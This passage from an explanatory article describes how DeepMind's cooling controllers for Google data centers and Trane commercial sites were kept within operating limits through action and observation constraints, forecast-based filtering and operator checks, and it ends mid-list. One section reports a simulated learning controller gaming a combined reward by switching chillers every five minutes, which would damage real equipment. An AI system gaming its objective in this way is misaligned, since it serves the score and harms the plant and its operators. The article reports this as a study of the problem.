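# How DeepMind's cooling controllers for data centers and commercial buildings were kept within operating limits

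## The cooling plant and the place of the learned controller in it

Many large buildings, including data centers, are cooled by a chiller plant, a system of chillers, cooling towers, pumps and pipes that produces cold water and releases the building's heat outdoors. Hand-written rules normally control the plant. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that Google had given this job to a controller built with its AI company DeepMind in several of its data centers. The controller used neural networks, models that engineers fit to past sensor data, to predict the effects of each possible change in settings.

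Three years later, a controller developed from that one ran the chiller plants of two commercial sites in live trials with Trane Technologies, a supplier of cooling equipment and building controls. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) named it BCOOLER, for "BVE-based COnstrained Optimization Learner with Ensemble Regularization", in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. BVE, or behavior value estimation, is a way of learning from logged operation. Both controllers changed equipment settings every few minutes without anyone approving each change, so the engineers had to build the operating limits into the software.

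### How the plant moves heat

A water-cooled plant has two loops of water that exchange heat but never mix. *WaterSense at Work* (2023), a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives typical temperatures for each stage. Chilled water at 38 to 45°F flows through heat exchangers in the building, warms by 10 to 20°F, and returns to the chiller, a refrigeration machine. In the chiller's evaporator, a refrigerant absorbs the heat and turns to gas. A compressor raises the gas's pressure, and the gas then becomes liquid again in the condenser as it gives up its heat to the second loop. The water in this loop, called condenser water, enters the condenser at 80 to 85°F and also warms by 10 to 20°F. It then flows outdoors to a cooling tower, where fans draw air past the water and some of it evaporates. Pumps drive both loops. Trane's *Cooling Towers and Condenser Water Systems* (2005)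 explains that the tower has to reject more heat than the building produced, because the compressor's energy also ends up in the condenser water.

Weather sets a floor under all this. The wet-bulb temperature is the lowest temperature that water can reach by evaporation alone, and it depends on how humid the air is. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, a DeepMind simulation of such a plant, use a formula for the tower that amounts to this:

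leaving temperature = entering temperature − f × (entering temperature − wet-bulb temperature)

Here f is a fraction between 0 and 1 that depends on pump and fan speed. Faster fans bring f closer to 1.

Data centers use a variant of the same arrangement. *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind patent, describes an example layout with no chiller. In that layout, servers heat the air, the air heats a loop of "process water", the loop passes its heat to the condenser water, and towers release it. In the Google data center used as a case study in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* (Gao, 2014), the chillers came on only once the towers were at full capacity. Some commercial plants can also cool without running their compressors when the weather is cold enough, which engineers call free cooling.

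### Why chillers and towers trade power

A chiller works more efficiently when the temperature difference between its chilled water and its condenser water is small. Colder condenser water therefore saves compressor power, but the tower fans have to run faster to produce it, and fan power rises with the cube of fan speed. In an example from Trane (2025), one tower fan at full speed draws 25 kW, while two fans at half speed, sharing the same water, draw a total of 6.25 kW. Trane also plots chiller power and tower power against condenser-water temperature, and their sum is lowest at an intermediate temperature.

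That point shifts with the load, the outdoor temperature, the humidity and the number of machines running, according to Luo and colleagues. The number of machines also has an optimum, which varies with the load. In data from one of their sites, with the wet-bulb temperature between 55 and 60°F, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons but less than one at 800 tons.

Whether the towers should run warmer or colder depends on whether the chillers are running. Gao raised the temperature of the water going to a Google server floor by 3°F, partly by letting the towers run warmer, and efficiency improved slightly in the hours when towers alone did the cooling, but not when chillers ran as well. At the commercial sites, BCOOLER saved power by setting the condenser water colder than the rules did. The two results are compatible because colder condenser water reduces the compressors'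 work, and no compressor runs when the towers cool alone. No single tower temperature suits both conditions, but the rules in Luo and colleagues' comparison held theirs constant.

The limits on a plant protect the servers, the building's occupants and the plant's own equipment. Servers need air and water within set temperatures and pressures, and occupants need rooms within a range of temperature and humidity. Some settings can harm the equipment. Trane's *Condenser Water Temperature Control*, a bulletin for one line of chillers, covers the minimum pressure difference those chillers require, and Gao notes that towers can ice up in winter. Settings that save energy are often close to these limits, so a program that minimizes energy will move the plant towards them unless something prevents it. For example, warmer chilled water saves energy but leaves less margin for the rooms, and colder condenser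 water saves compressor power but leaves less margin for the chiller.

### Setpoints, rules and the layer above them

An operator or a program controls each compressor or pump by giving it a setpoint, a target value such as a water temperature. A local control loop then adjusts the machine until the sensor reading matches the target. If the setpoint for water leaving a chiller drops by a degree, the loop speeds up the compressor.

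Supervisory control, the layer above, determines the setpoints and which machines run. In most plants, it follows the Sequence of Operations (SOO), a set of rules that engineers write from experience and basic physics. The on-site building management system (BMS) reads the sensors and commands the equipment, normally according to the SOO. For the commercial trials, a modification let the BMS switch between following the SOO and accepting recommendations from outside.

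BCOOLER took over the supervisory layer and left the local loops unchanged. At one site, an action consisted of twelve values, including a temperature setpoint for each of three chillers, a tower temperature, a condenser water flow rate, and the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps to run. Each complete combination of values is a candidate action, called a "setting slate" in the patents. Working at this level gives some protection because the local loops still control the approach to a poorly chosen target, but it doesn't protect against a target that is itself unsafe.

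### Tons, kW per ton and PUE

Engineers measure a plant's load, the heat it has to remove, in tons of refrigeration. One ton is about 3.5 kW of heat. Dividing the plant's electrical power by its load gives kW per ton, a common measure of efficiency. Lower values are better. A plant running at 0.7 kW per ton removes about five units of heat for each unit of electricity.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so 1.0 would mean no overhead. Gao reports that Google's fleet averaged 1.12 in 2013, or 12 units of overhead for every 100 used by the computing equipment. Gao cautions that PUE is a ratio and does not show total consumption. For instance, it falls when servers are busier, even if no one has changed the cooling system.

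The choice of measure changes how large an improvement looks. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) equates a 40 percent cut in cooling energy with a 15 percent cut in PUE overhead, because overhead also includes electrical losses and other items besides cooling. The 2018 post used kW per ton. PUE makes little sense for a shopping center or a campus, and BCOOLER's objective was the chiller plant's total energy use.

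### From a prediction model to direct control

The work began at Google as a side project. *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014) describes how Jim Gao, an engineer on the data center team, taught himself machine learning and started building models from the operating data he already had. His network took 19 inputs, including server load, weather, tower temperature setpoints and the numbers of pumps, towers and chillers running. He trained and tested it on 184,435 samples taken five minutes apart, roughly two years of operation, and it predicted PUE with a mean error of 0.004. That figure probably understates the error on new data, because Gao shuffled the samples before setting some aside for testing. Many test points therefore lay within minutes of a training point, when the plant was in nearly the same state.

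The 2014 model only made predictions, and engineers decided how to use them. For example, when a data center had to take servers offline for a few days, the team used the model to rearrange the cooling for that period.

By 2016 DeepMind had joined the project and the software was recommending settings, which operators vetted and carried out by hand. Evans and Gao describe an ensemble (several networks trained to make the same prediction) that forecast average future PUE. Two further ensembles forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that a recommendation that looked efficient but would break an operating limit could be caught in advance. Both later controllers also used separate models for finding savings and for checking limits.

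The operators told Gamble and Gao that they had learned useful practices from the earlier system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, which saves energy because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. But they said that carrying out the system's advice took too much effort and supervision, and they wanted similar savings without the manual work. The 2018 system provided this by applying settings itself. Operators had previously been able to reject a setting by not entering it, so automatic checks had to replace that safeguard.

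The commercial trials followed in 2021. One site was a university, where BCOOLER ran a chiller plant serving several buildings. The other was a single complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, and BCOOLER and the SOO controlled the plant on alternate days.

### Five minutes of operation

Every five minutes, the 2018 system sent a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors to Google's cloud. Neural networks there predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature. The software ruled out combinations that failed the operators' safety constraints or in which it had low confidence, then chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest. The data center's local control system checked this choice again, against its own list of constraints, before carrying it out.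 Operators could leave AI control at any point, and the plant then went back to its ordinary rules. This handover, whether automatic or manual, is called reversion.

BCOOLER ran on the same schedule. It used 50 selected measurements to score up to about 100,000 candidate actions, and had to finish within a minute so that the measurements were still current. The BMS then ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment, so the plant did not always carry out exactly the action BCOOLER had sent.

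### What commercial buildings added

Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centers, but the buildings were harder to run. The first reason was that there were more things to control. BCOOLER handled several chillers and chose how many chillers and pumps to run, which the data center system had not done. Every added setting multiplies the number of combinations. With only four values allowed for each continuous setting, there were about 10 million candidate actions before any limits applied.

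Cooling load can also change more often in a commercial building than in a Google data center, where it tends to be stable. People coming and going, sunlight, outdoor air and lighting all affect the building's load, so a forecast made at a quiet moment can soon be out of date.

More equipment also meant more limits, with 59 on the commands BCOOLER could send and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The team found that the data center algorithm was not enough on its own to handle the extra equipment and limits, so they added rules based on knowledge of cooling plants. These rules narrowed the search and took some decisions away from the learned model.

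### What the sources can support

The two systems are not equally well documented. For the 2018 controller, the main first-hand account is Gamble and Gao's post, which is short and written for a general audience. It names eight safety mechanisms but explains only a few of them. It does not give the network sizes, list the constraints or report how often any check was triggered.

Two patent families add some detail. Evans and colleagues' patent, which DeepMind filed in January 2017, covers the choice of settings. *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022) covers the on-site part of the system, where a local controller accepts or refuses proposals from the cloud. This application goes back to a provisional filing of April 2017. Its inventors were close to the real system and include the two people who wrote the 2018 post,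 the data center operator quoted in it, and Jerry Luo, who was later first author on the BCOOLER paper.

A patent describes designs that its owner wants to protect, but it doesn't prove that anyone used them. Much of the text describes what a system "can" or "may" do, and the later application extends the same claims to power plants and factories. The patent and the deployed controller seem to differ on at least one point. Evans and colleagues include the number of running water pumps among the settings a system might choose, but Luo and colleagues list control of pump numbers among BCOOLER's additions to the data center work. Where only a patent describes a mechanism, the safe reading is that engineers had designed it by 2017 and that the 2018 controller may have used it.

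BCOOLER is better documented. Luo and colleagues give the algorithm, its main parameters and the ranges of its actions, and they openly describe what went wrong. They all worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, the companies that built and tested the system. Their numbers cannot replace the missing ones from 2018, because a similar algorithm may have had quite different settings in a plant with fewer things to control.

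## How operators' limits were written down, and how the lists went wrong

BCOOLER's task was to run the plant on as little energy as possible without breaking any limit on a list. Luo and colleagues state it as a constrained optimization problem, which in slightly simplified form is:

minimize the expected energy use from now until time T

subject to x ≤ a(t) ≤ y at every time step t

and to c(s(t), …, s(Tc)) ≤ u

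Here a(t) is the action BCOOLER sends at step t, and x and y are the lowest and highest values it may contain. That line represents the action constraints, which limit commands. The last line represents the observation constraints, which limit what the sensors will read. In it, s(t) to s(Tc) are the sensor readings from step t to a later time Tc, c is a function of those readings, such as their maximum, and u is the bound on its value.

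The full formula can give later energy use less weight than earlier energy use. In practice the team weighted every step in a fixed period equally, partly because facility managers find that easier to understand. The end times T and Tc can differ, since an action may affect energy use and a temperature at different speeds. In the trials both were 15 minutes ahead.

### Limits on commands and limits on readings

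BCOOLER had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. A simple action constraint is a1 ≤ 42, where a1 is the temperature setpoint of one chiller. The program discards any candidate action with a setpoint above 42 before it sends anything. This check needs no forecast, so the team could require that BCOOLER never break an action constraint.

A simple observation constraint is max(θ1, …, θTc) ≤ 45, where the θ values are successive readings of one temperature sensor. With a reading every five minutes and a horizon of 15 minutes, it covers the next three readings, and a single reading of 46 breaks it. BCOOLER has to choose an action before any of those readings is taken, so it relies on a model's forecast. A reading may still exceed 45 because the forecast is wrong, the weather changes, or an earlier action is still warming the water. On a hot afternoon, with every chiller near full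 capacity, there may be no action that keeps the readings at or below 45.

The guarantee on action constraints covers only the command. In one case that Luo and colleagues describe, a sensor on the main supply pipe determined whether the water met its 45°F limit, while each chiller used its own sensor to reach its setpoint. The chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main one, so a setpoint of 45°F produced water that the main sensor measured at 43°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to 45°F. An action constraint of 45°F on the setpoint would have ruled this out and wasted energy. If the chiller's sensor had instead read 2°F lower than the main one, that constraint would have let the supply water reach 47°F. An observation constraint on the main sensor's reading works in both situations, provided that sensor is correct.

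### Why the team did not put a price on violations

Small violations of the observation constraints were acceptable. A soft constraint would allow them by letting the controller exceed a limit and applying a penalty when it does. But someone has to choose the penalty by deciding, for example, how many kilowatt-hours it is worth using to avoid five minutes at one degree over the limit. The team found it very hard to get such numbers. A hard constraint doesn't need them, but nobody could guarantee that future readings would satisfy it.

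BCOOLER's design falls between the two. The program discards every candidate action that the models predict will break an observation constraint, so the constraints hold if the predictions are right. Engineers made further adjustments by hand where this was not enough.

*Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Dutta and colleagues, 2022), by several of the same researchers, shows how penalties can go wrong in a simulated plant with two chillers. The researchers wanted the chillers to take turns running for a few hours each, so that both would wear equally. They combined this goal with energy use and temperature limits in a single score, which the learning program tried to maximize. The equal-wear part of the score measured how evenly the chillers had shared the running time so far.

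One standard learning algorithm responded by switching the chillers on and off every five minutes, which would damage real machines. It did so because the score for equal wear is zero while only one chiller has run. A program that waits four hours before changing over gets no points for equal wear during that time, while one that alternates from the start soon gets close to the maximum. The algorithm that switched every five minutes ended training with a slightly higher total score than a design that changed over every few hours, although the slower-switching design used 10 percent less energy. Wong and colleagues also tried penalizing frequent switching, but the programs then failed to learn anything useful.

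A list of separate limits avoids this kind of trade-off, because the controller may not break a limit however much energy that would save. But someone still has to think of each limit and write it correctly.

### The facility configuration

The team wrote BCOOLER's limits into a facility configuration, a separate specification for each site. It listed the sensors the controller could read, the actions it could take, the objective, and the constraints. It also gave a step size for each continuous setting, because equipment can't follow arbitrarily small changes.

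Luo and colleagues list the range of each setting at one site. For example, chiller setpoints could run from 40 to 52°F, and condenser water flow from 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute. The tower temperature could range from 40 to 100°F, which is too wide to protect much by itself. Even counting both ends of all twelve ranges separately, they make up only 24 of the 59 constraints. Many of the others probably link several settings or depend on the state of the plant, since the configuration accepts inequalities that mix actions and sensor readings. Together, the action constraints ruled out about 99% of possible combinations.

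To keep the forecasting manageable, the team required each observation constraint to apply to one sensor that BCOOLER's actions could affect. Any complexity had to go in the bound, which could be a formula containing constants and other readings. The neural networks forecast that sensor's highest or lowest value, and the program compared the forecast with the bound.

An engineer can raise an existing bound from 45 to 46 by editing the configuration, without retraining the networks, because they forecast the temperature itself. Adding a forgotten limit on another sensor takes more work, because the networks need a new output and data to train it.

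### A limit that moves with the weather

Some bounds were complicated formulas. Luo and colleagues give this one:

t1 ≤ min(h3, 3 + max(h1, min(l1, l1 + (h1 − l1)/(h2 − l2) × (o1 − l2))))

The paper identifies t1 as a temperature measurement and describes the other symbols only as a mixture of measurements and values chosen by the facility manager. The formula makes sense if o1 is the outdoor temperature and the rest are the manager's values. The innermost part is then a straight line that falls from l1 to h1 as the outdoor temperature rises from l2 to h2. When the outdoor temperature is outside that range, the inner "min" and the "max" keep the result between h1 and l1. The formula then adds a tolerance of 3 degrees and caps the total at h3.

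For example, with the invented values l1 = 50, h1 = 44, l2 = 50, h2 = 80 and h3 = 52, the line falls by 0.2 degrees for each degree the outdoor temperature rises. At 65 degrees outdoors it gives 50 − 0.2 × 15 = 47, which is between 44 and 50. Adding 3 gives 50, which is below the cap of 52, so t1 may be at most 50. At 85 degrees outdoors the line gives 43. The "max" raises this to 44, and adding 3 gives a limit of 47.

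| Outdoor measurement, o1 | Upper limit on t1 |
|---|---|
| 45 | 52 |
| 55 | 52 |
| 65 | 50 |
| 75 | 48 |
| 85 | 47 |

If t1 is the temperature of the chilled water, the limit requires colder water on hot days, when the building needs more cooling, and permits warmer water on mild days, which saves energy. A single fixed limit would have to be 47 all year to give the same protection in hot weather, and the plant would lose those savings.

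The drawback is that mistakes are harder to see. If someone swaps the values of l1 and h1, entering them as 44 and 50, the inner "min" can never exceed 44 and the "max" always returns 50. Adding 3 gives 53, which the cap reduces to 52, so the limit is 52 in all weather. The program reports no error, and the limit is correct on mild days, but on an 85-degree day it is 5 degrees too loose. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the computed limit with the intended one on a hot day.

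### The narrow operating range of 2018

Gamble and Gao say the team kept the 2018 data center controller to a "narrower operating regime" for safety and reliability. The narrower range may have partly replaced the vetting that operators had done by hand.

Gamble and Gao acknowledge that the narrow range gave up some energy savings, but they don't say how much or which settings the team restricted. Savings rose from 12 to about 30 percent in the first nine months, which they attribute to more data. This increase doesn't show how much was lost to the narrow range, because they describe widening it as something still to come, "as the technology matures".

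The 2017 patents suggest what such limits may have looked like. Checking the temperature and pressure limits in the patent by Evans and colleagues requires a forecast, as checking BCOOLER's observation constraints did. Gao and colleagues describe an on-site controller that compares each proposed setting with a predefined range or a maximum rate of change. It can also compare current sensor readings with acceptable ranges. Neither check needs a forecast, but the second can detect a problem only once a reading is out of range.

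In one example from Gao and colleagues, ten cooling towers are running, the limit is ten, and the controller rejects a proposal to start an eleventh. Such a cautious limit can waste energy. Spreading the same airflow over eleven identical fans instead of ten would in theory cut fan power by about 17 percent, because each fan would run more slowly. The limit prevents that saving even if running the eleventh tower would be harmless.

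Narrow limits can also buffer against imperfect control. In their simulation, Wong and colleagues wanted to keep a temperature between 50 and 60°F. They got the best results by training the programs to stay between 53 and 57°F, because the building's load varied so much and the chillers could only partly compensate.

### Limits that nobody had needed to write

Before the commercial trials, the DeepMind team drew up the list of constraints with Trane and the facility managers, drawing also on its own experience from earlier projects. According to Luo and colleagues, a facility manager could easily tell whether something was wrong in a particular situation, but listing every such situation in advance was very difficult, and expressing the list mathematically was harder still. The managers had never had to do this before.

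Operators had never had to write these limits down, because a plant run by the sequence of operations (SOO) can stay within a limit that appears nowhere in its rules. For example, the SOO kept the condenser water setpoint constant, so no one had to decide how low it could safely go in each kind of weather. BCOOLER considered many values for that setpoint and favored whichever used the least energy, so the team needed explicit limits.

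The managers also chose some of the numbers in the action constraints. Luo and colleagues write that translating the managers' knowledge into constraints was error-prone. The errors they describe mostly made the limits too strict.

### When no action satisfied the list

In some five-minute cycles, BCOOLER produced no action and control went back to the SOO. The engineers found that the successive filters had removed every candidate action. They traced this to a group of conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to correct them.

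Limits can conflict even when each looks reasonable. In an invented example, the condenser water pumps have three limits. At least as many pumps must run as chillers, each running pump must carry at least 1,000 gallons per minute, and the total flow must not exceed 2,500 gallons per minute. BCOOLER can satisfy all three with one or two chillers running. Three chillers require at least three pumps and 3,000 gallons per minute, so no action satisfies every limit. An engineer who compared the limits in pairs would find no conflict, because any two can be met together. The conflict also arises only when the load is high enough to need three chillers.

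Conflicts between limits are harder to foresee when the limits change with the weather, because two limits that are compatible in April may conflict in July. Even a careful review before the trial could miss them. Luo and colleagues found that the agent did not behave as they expected under the full set of constraints.

BCOOLER could run out of candidate actions even when the operators' limits were consistent with each other. It also discarded actions based on forecasts, with an extra margin where the networks disagreed, so a bad forecast or a wide margin could eliminate the last candidates. A software bug could do the same. These causes need different remedies, and loosening a limit would not correct a bad forecast.

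### When the SOO did what BCOOLER could not

Other overly strict limits left BCOOLER with some actions but excluded better ones. The team found these limits by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the SOO. Several times, the SOO had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The team then worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

This comparison reveals an overly strict limit only if the SOO crosses it, so it can't show whether limits are too tight on settings the SOO never goes near. BCOOLER found savings at such settings, for example by using colder condenser water.

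Sensor readings sometimes exceeded the same observation constraints under both controllers, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the constraints were too tight. This is reasonable if the plant had run that way for years without complaints or damage. But the same readings could also come from a plant that had never quite met the managers' requirements. Someone has to know why the limit exists to tell which explanation is right.

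### The risk in relaxing a limit

When the SOO has taken an action, that is good evidence that the action is acceptable in those circumstances. But a relaxed limit usually applies more widely. Suppose the list caps chilled water at 46°F, and the records show that the SOO ran it at 48°F on several nights when the building was nearly empty. If the engineers raise the cap to 48°F, BCOOLER can also use 48°F at noon in a full building. It would probably do so often, because warmer water saves energy.

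The engineers could reduce this risk by relaxing the limit only under certain conditions, as the formula with the outdoor measurement does, but that would make the limit more complicated and leave more room for mistakes.

A more serious problem is that these ways of finding faults reveal only limits that are too strict. The sign is either an empty set of candidates or an SOO action that BCOOLER's limits forbid. A limit that is missing or too loose produces neither sign. It gives BCOOLER more actions to choose from, and energy savings may go up. A limit of 45 meant in Fahrenheit has the same effect if the sensor reports in Celsius, since chilled water will never reach 45°C. All the changes to the list that Luo and colleagues describe either resolved a conflict or loosened a limit. A team that corrects only the faults these signs reveal will tend to loosen its limits over time.

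Some protections didn't depend on the list. The BMS still ran its own safety checks, and DeepMind and Trane could each turn BCOOLER off if its recommendations worried them. Turning it off relies on people recognizing a bad situation, which facility managers could do well, but only after BCOOLER has proposed or taken the action. For future versions, Luo and colleagues suggest using direct human feedback to teach the controller how to behave. Managers could then correct examples instead of listing every limit beforehand.

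Luo and colleagues write that they worked with Trane to fix the conflicts and relax the limits, and elsewhere that resolving a conflict meant working with the facility manager to learn which constraints were really necessary. They do not say whose approval a change needed, what evidence was enough to justify it, or how many limits they relaxed and by how much.

These details matter because the parties had different stakes. Trane knew the equipment well, but it was also a partner in a trial that aimed to show energy savings, and looser limits allow larger savings. A facility manager has more to lose from uncomfortable rooms or a damaged chiller. Relaxing a limit also means that some readings that would have been violations no longer count as such, so compliance rates from before and after the change are not comparable.

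Gamble and Gao state more explicitly who had authority over the 2018 system's limits, writing that the local check leaves the data center's operators in "full control of the operating boundaries". The people who set the limits were therefore also responsible for the plant. Gamble and Gao announce that the operating range will widen, but they do not say who would decide that the technology was mature enough.

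## Discarding actions predicted to break a limit

An observation constraint applies to future sensor readings, so checking it requires a forecast. Google's software already made such forecasts in 2016, when operators still carried out its advice by hand. Besides the networks that predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), it had networks that predicted the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour. BCOOLER forecast the readings subject to 24 limits and discarded every action that seemed likely to break one.

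### Limits first, then efficiency

Evans and Gao write that the 2016 software used its temperature and pressure forecasts to simulate actions that the PUE model had already recommended. The patent that DeepMind filed in January 2017 describes the opposite order, in which the system tests actions before choosing an efficient one.

In the patent, Evans and colleagues first turn every continuous setting into a list of fixed values. A valve position between 0 and 1, for example, becomes 21 values spaced 0.05 apart. The program then lists every possible combination of values. One combination might set the cooling towers to 68 degrees, their bypass valve to 27 degrees, the condenser water pumps to 500 rpm and the number of running cooling units to 10.

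For each combination, constraint models forecast the quantities that have limits, such as the water temperature over the next hour. A limit can have one model or several, and the program merges their outputs into a single score for that limit. It removes any combination that fails the threshold for even one limit. The efficiency models score only the remaining combinations, and in the simplest version the program chooses the one with the lowest average predicted PUE.

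Filtering candidates before or after ranking them by efficiency leads to the same action if the software responds to a failed test by trying the next most efficient candidate. If it tests only its first choice, a failure leaves it with nothing to recommend. Operators who received no usable advice could keep the current settings, but a program in direct control needs a permitted action in every cycle. Filtering first takes more computing because the constraint models have to run even on candidates that are too inefficient to be chosen.

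Listing every combination of settings soon becomes impractical. If each setting can take 21 values, five settings give about 4 million combinations and seven give 1.8 billion. Google's edition of the 2018 announcement, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), mentions billions of potential actions and a confidence estimate for every one. If the networks scored all of them, they scored at least 10,000 times as many as BCOOLER did in a cycle of the same length. But the figure may count all possible actions, including many that the networks never scored.

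### Building BCOOLER's list of candidates

Seven of BCOOLER's twelve settings were continuous: three chiller temperatures, the tower temperature, the condenser water flow, the pressure difference in the chilled water loop, and the water temperature for free cooling. The other five were whole numbers. BCOOLER could run 0 to 3 chillers with their compressors on, 0 to 3 chillers in free cooling, 1 to 3 towers, 1 to 3 condenser water pumps, and 1 to 3 chilled water pumps.

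With four values for each continuous setting, the number of combinations is:

4⁷ × (4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3) = 16,384 × 432 ≈ 7.1 million

This matches the "order of 10M" that Luo and colleagues report. Four values are very few for a range such as 40 to 100°F, but using eight would raise the total to about 900 million.

The program avoided building most of these combinations by adding one setting at a time and applying the relevant action constraints before adding the next. Suppose it starts with the number of chillers and the number of condenser water pumps, which form 12 pairs, and one limit requires at least as many pumps as chillers. Three pairs fail: two chillers with one pump, three with one, and three with two. Each pair can be extended into about 590,000 complete actions, so rejecting these three avoids generating nearly 1.8 million.

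This shortcut works for action constraints because the program can check many of them on a partly built action. The temperature forecasts need all twelve values, so the program can check the observation constraints only after the list is complete. By then, about 100,000 candidates were typically left.

The program drew values for the continuous settings at random, mostly close to each setting's previous value. The sizes of the changes followed a log-uniform distribution, which makes a change of between 1 and 2 degrees as likely as one of between 2 and 4. For example, if a chiller setpoint is at 44°F and may rise by 0.5 to 8 degrees, half of the upward draws will be less than 2 degrees, compared with a fifth if the draws were spread evenly. The controller could therefore make fine adjustments in most cycles and still consider a few large ones. The largest allowed step also limited how far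 a setting could move in five minutes.

Because the actions are sampled at random, the list may not include the best one. In principle, it could also miss every action that meets the observation constraints, especially when only a large change would help. Control would then return to the SOO even though the limits did not conflict.

If the constraints left more than 100,000 candidates, the program thinned the list at random. With 250,000, for instance, it kept each one with a probability of 40 percent. This kept the computing time predictable but took no account of which candidates looked safest or most efficient. With ten networks in the ensemble, a list of 100,000 required a million network evaluations, each producing 25 forecasts, within BCOOLER's one-minute limit.

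### What the networks forecast

Each network's 62 inputs were 50 sensor measurements and the 12 values of a candidate action. Within a cycle, the measurements are the same for every candidate, so a network's forecasts can differ only because of the action. If the network's output doesn't depend on the action, every candidate gets the same forecast and the network can't be used to filter them. The team found this fault in its early models.

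BCOOLER's network had 25 outputs, one forecasting energy use and one for each of the 24 observation constraints. The patent describes separate models for separate limits, whereas BCOOLER's network combined several "towers", each with its own selection of inputs. A flow rate may depend mainly on its setpoint and a few measurements near the pump, but energy use depends on almost every setting. Within a tower, the forecasts shared one layer of the network, and then each had two layers of its own.

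For energy, the network forecast average power over the next 15 minutes. For each constraint, it forecast the highest or lowest of the next three readings. This is enough to test the limit, but it doesn't show how long a violation lasts, because the value is the same whether a sensor reads 45.5 once or three times.

BCOOLER's filter looked 15 minutes ahead, a quarter of the one-hour horizon that Evans and Gao describe. Forecasting over the shorter period is usually easier, and BCOOLER could choose a new action every five minutes. However, the filter would accept an action that kept the water below 45°F for 15 minutes even if it let the water rise to 46°F after 25. This would be a problem if no later action could still stop the rise.

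Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) argue in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that actions in physical systems such as cooling have fairly short-term effects, so adjusting one or a few steps is usually enough to stay within a limit, provided that the limit leaves some slack. Their co-authors include Todd Hester, an inventor on the 2017 patent, and Cosmin Paduraru, joint lead author on BCOOLER. The paper's tests used simulated balls and spaceships, so the results support the argument for cooling systems only by analogy. The number of running chillers has effects lasting hours, so BCOOLER's team left that choice to fixed rules.

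### Why the targets came from the log

To train these networks, the team needed a target for each logged step, meaning the value the network should have forecast. BCOOLER's targets came directly from the log. For an action at 2:00, the program could take the highest of the readings at 2:05, 2:10 and 2:15. Researchers call this a Monte Carlo target.

The main alternative is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which takes only the next step from the log and uses the network's own forecast for the rest. For energy use over three steps, the two targets are:

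Monte Carlo target = e₁ + e₂ + e₃

TD target = e₁ + Q(s₁, a₁)

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the energy used in each step. Q(s₁, a₁) is the network's forecast of the remaining energy use, given the state s₁ after the first step and the next action a₁. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that a TD target is available after one step, while a Monte Carlo target requires the complete episode. BCOOLER therefore had to wait only 15 minutes for a TD target.

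One reason Luo and colleagues give for choosing Monte Carlo targets is that TD is particularly hard to use for maximum and minimum values. They don't explain the difficulty, but an invented example shows a likely cause. Suppose the first reading is 45°F, and the highest of the later readings is equally likely to be 44 or 46. The network predicts the average of those two values, 45, so a TD-style target, which is the higher of the first reading and the prediction, is also 45. But the highest reading overall is equally likely to be 45 or 46, which averages 45.5. The TD-style target is half a degree too low, and underestimating the maximum is dangerous when there is an upper limit. Sums don't have this problem, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

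Another reason is that some actions are rare in the log. TD can use one controller's log to estimate how well a new controller would perform, by letting a₁ be the action the new controller would choose. If the log has few examples of that action, the forecast for it may be badly wrong, and the error becomes part of the target. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) describes how such errors can spread as the network keeps learning from its own forecasts.

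Behavior value estimation, the "BVE" in BCOOLER's name, avoids this problem. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021), the network learns only how well the logged controller's actions turned out. The new controller makes a single improvement on the logged one, by picking the action with the best forecast while it is running. This doesn't guarantee the best possible controller, but BCOOLER repeated the process every day with new data.

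For each candidate action, BCOOLER forecasts the highest reading over three steps, but the candidate is only the first action in that period. The forecast also reflects what the logged controller tended to do in the other two steps. If BCOOLER now acts differently in those steps, the highest reading can differ from the forecast even if the network learned the log perfectly.

TD would also have needed far more computation. The program would have had to search up to 100,000 candidates for every training example to find the new controller's choice of a₁. A month of data contained about 10,000 examples, so one pass through it could have required a billion evaluations per network.

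The concerns about rare actions and the amount of computation apply only if a₁ is the new controller's choice. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* itself uses a form of TD that avoids both problems by taking a₁ to be the next action in the log. The difficulty with maximum and minimum values would remain even then, so it is probably the strongest of these reasons.

Luo and colleagues cite *TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that a fixed horizon need not reduce performance. The study compared Monte Carlo with a fixed horizon to a TD method on video games. Monte Carlo scored higher on all three standard tests in a 3D game, for example 84.4 against 75.7 in a navigation task, but on only one of five Atari games. In Pong it scored −4.2 against 8.9. The study concentrated on images and discrete actions, so it is weak evidence for a chiller plant that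 the software represents with 62 numbers.

TD can also be used with a fixed horizon. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a version that learns a separate forecast for each horizon length, which prevents errors from feeding back into themselves. For BCOOLER's three steps, this would have meant learning three forecasts when one was enough, with little benefit from TD over so short a horizon.

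### How the filter chooses an action

Once every candidate has its forecasts, the choice takes two steps. If the program uses only the average forecast of the ten networks, the steps for upper limits are:

1. Keep action a only if μc(a) ≤ u for every observation constraint.
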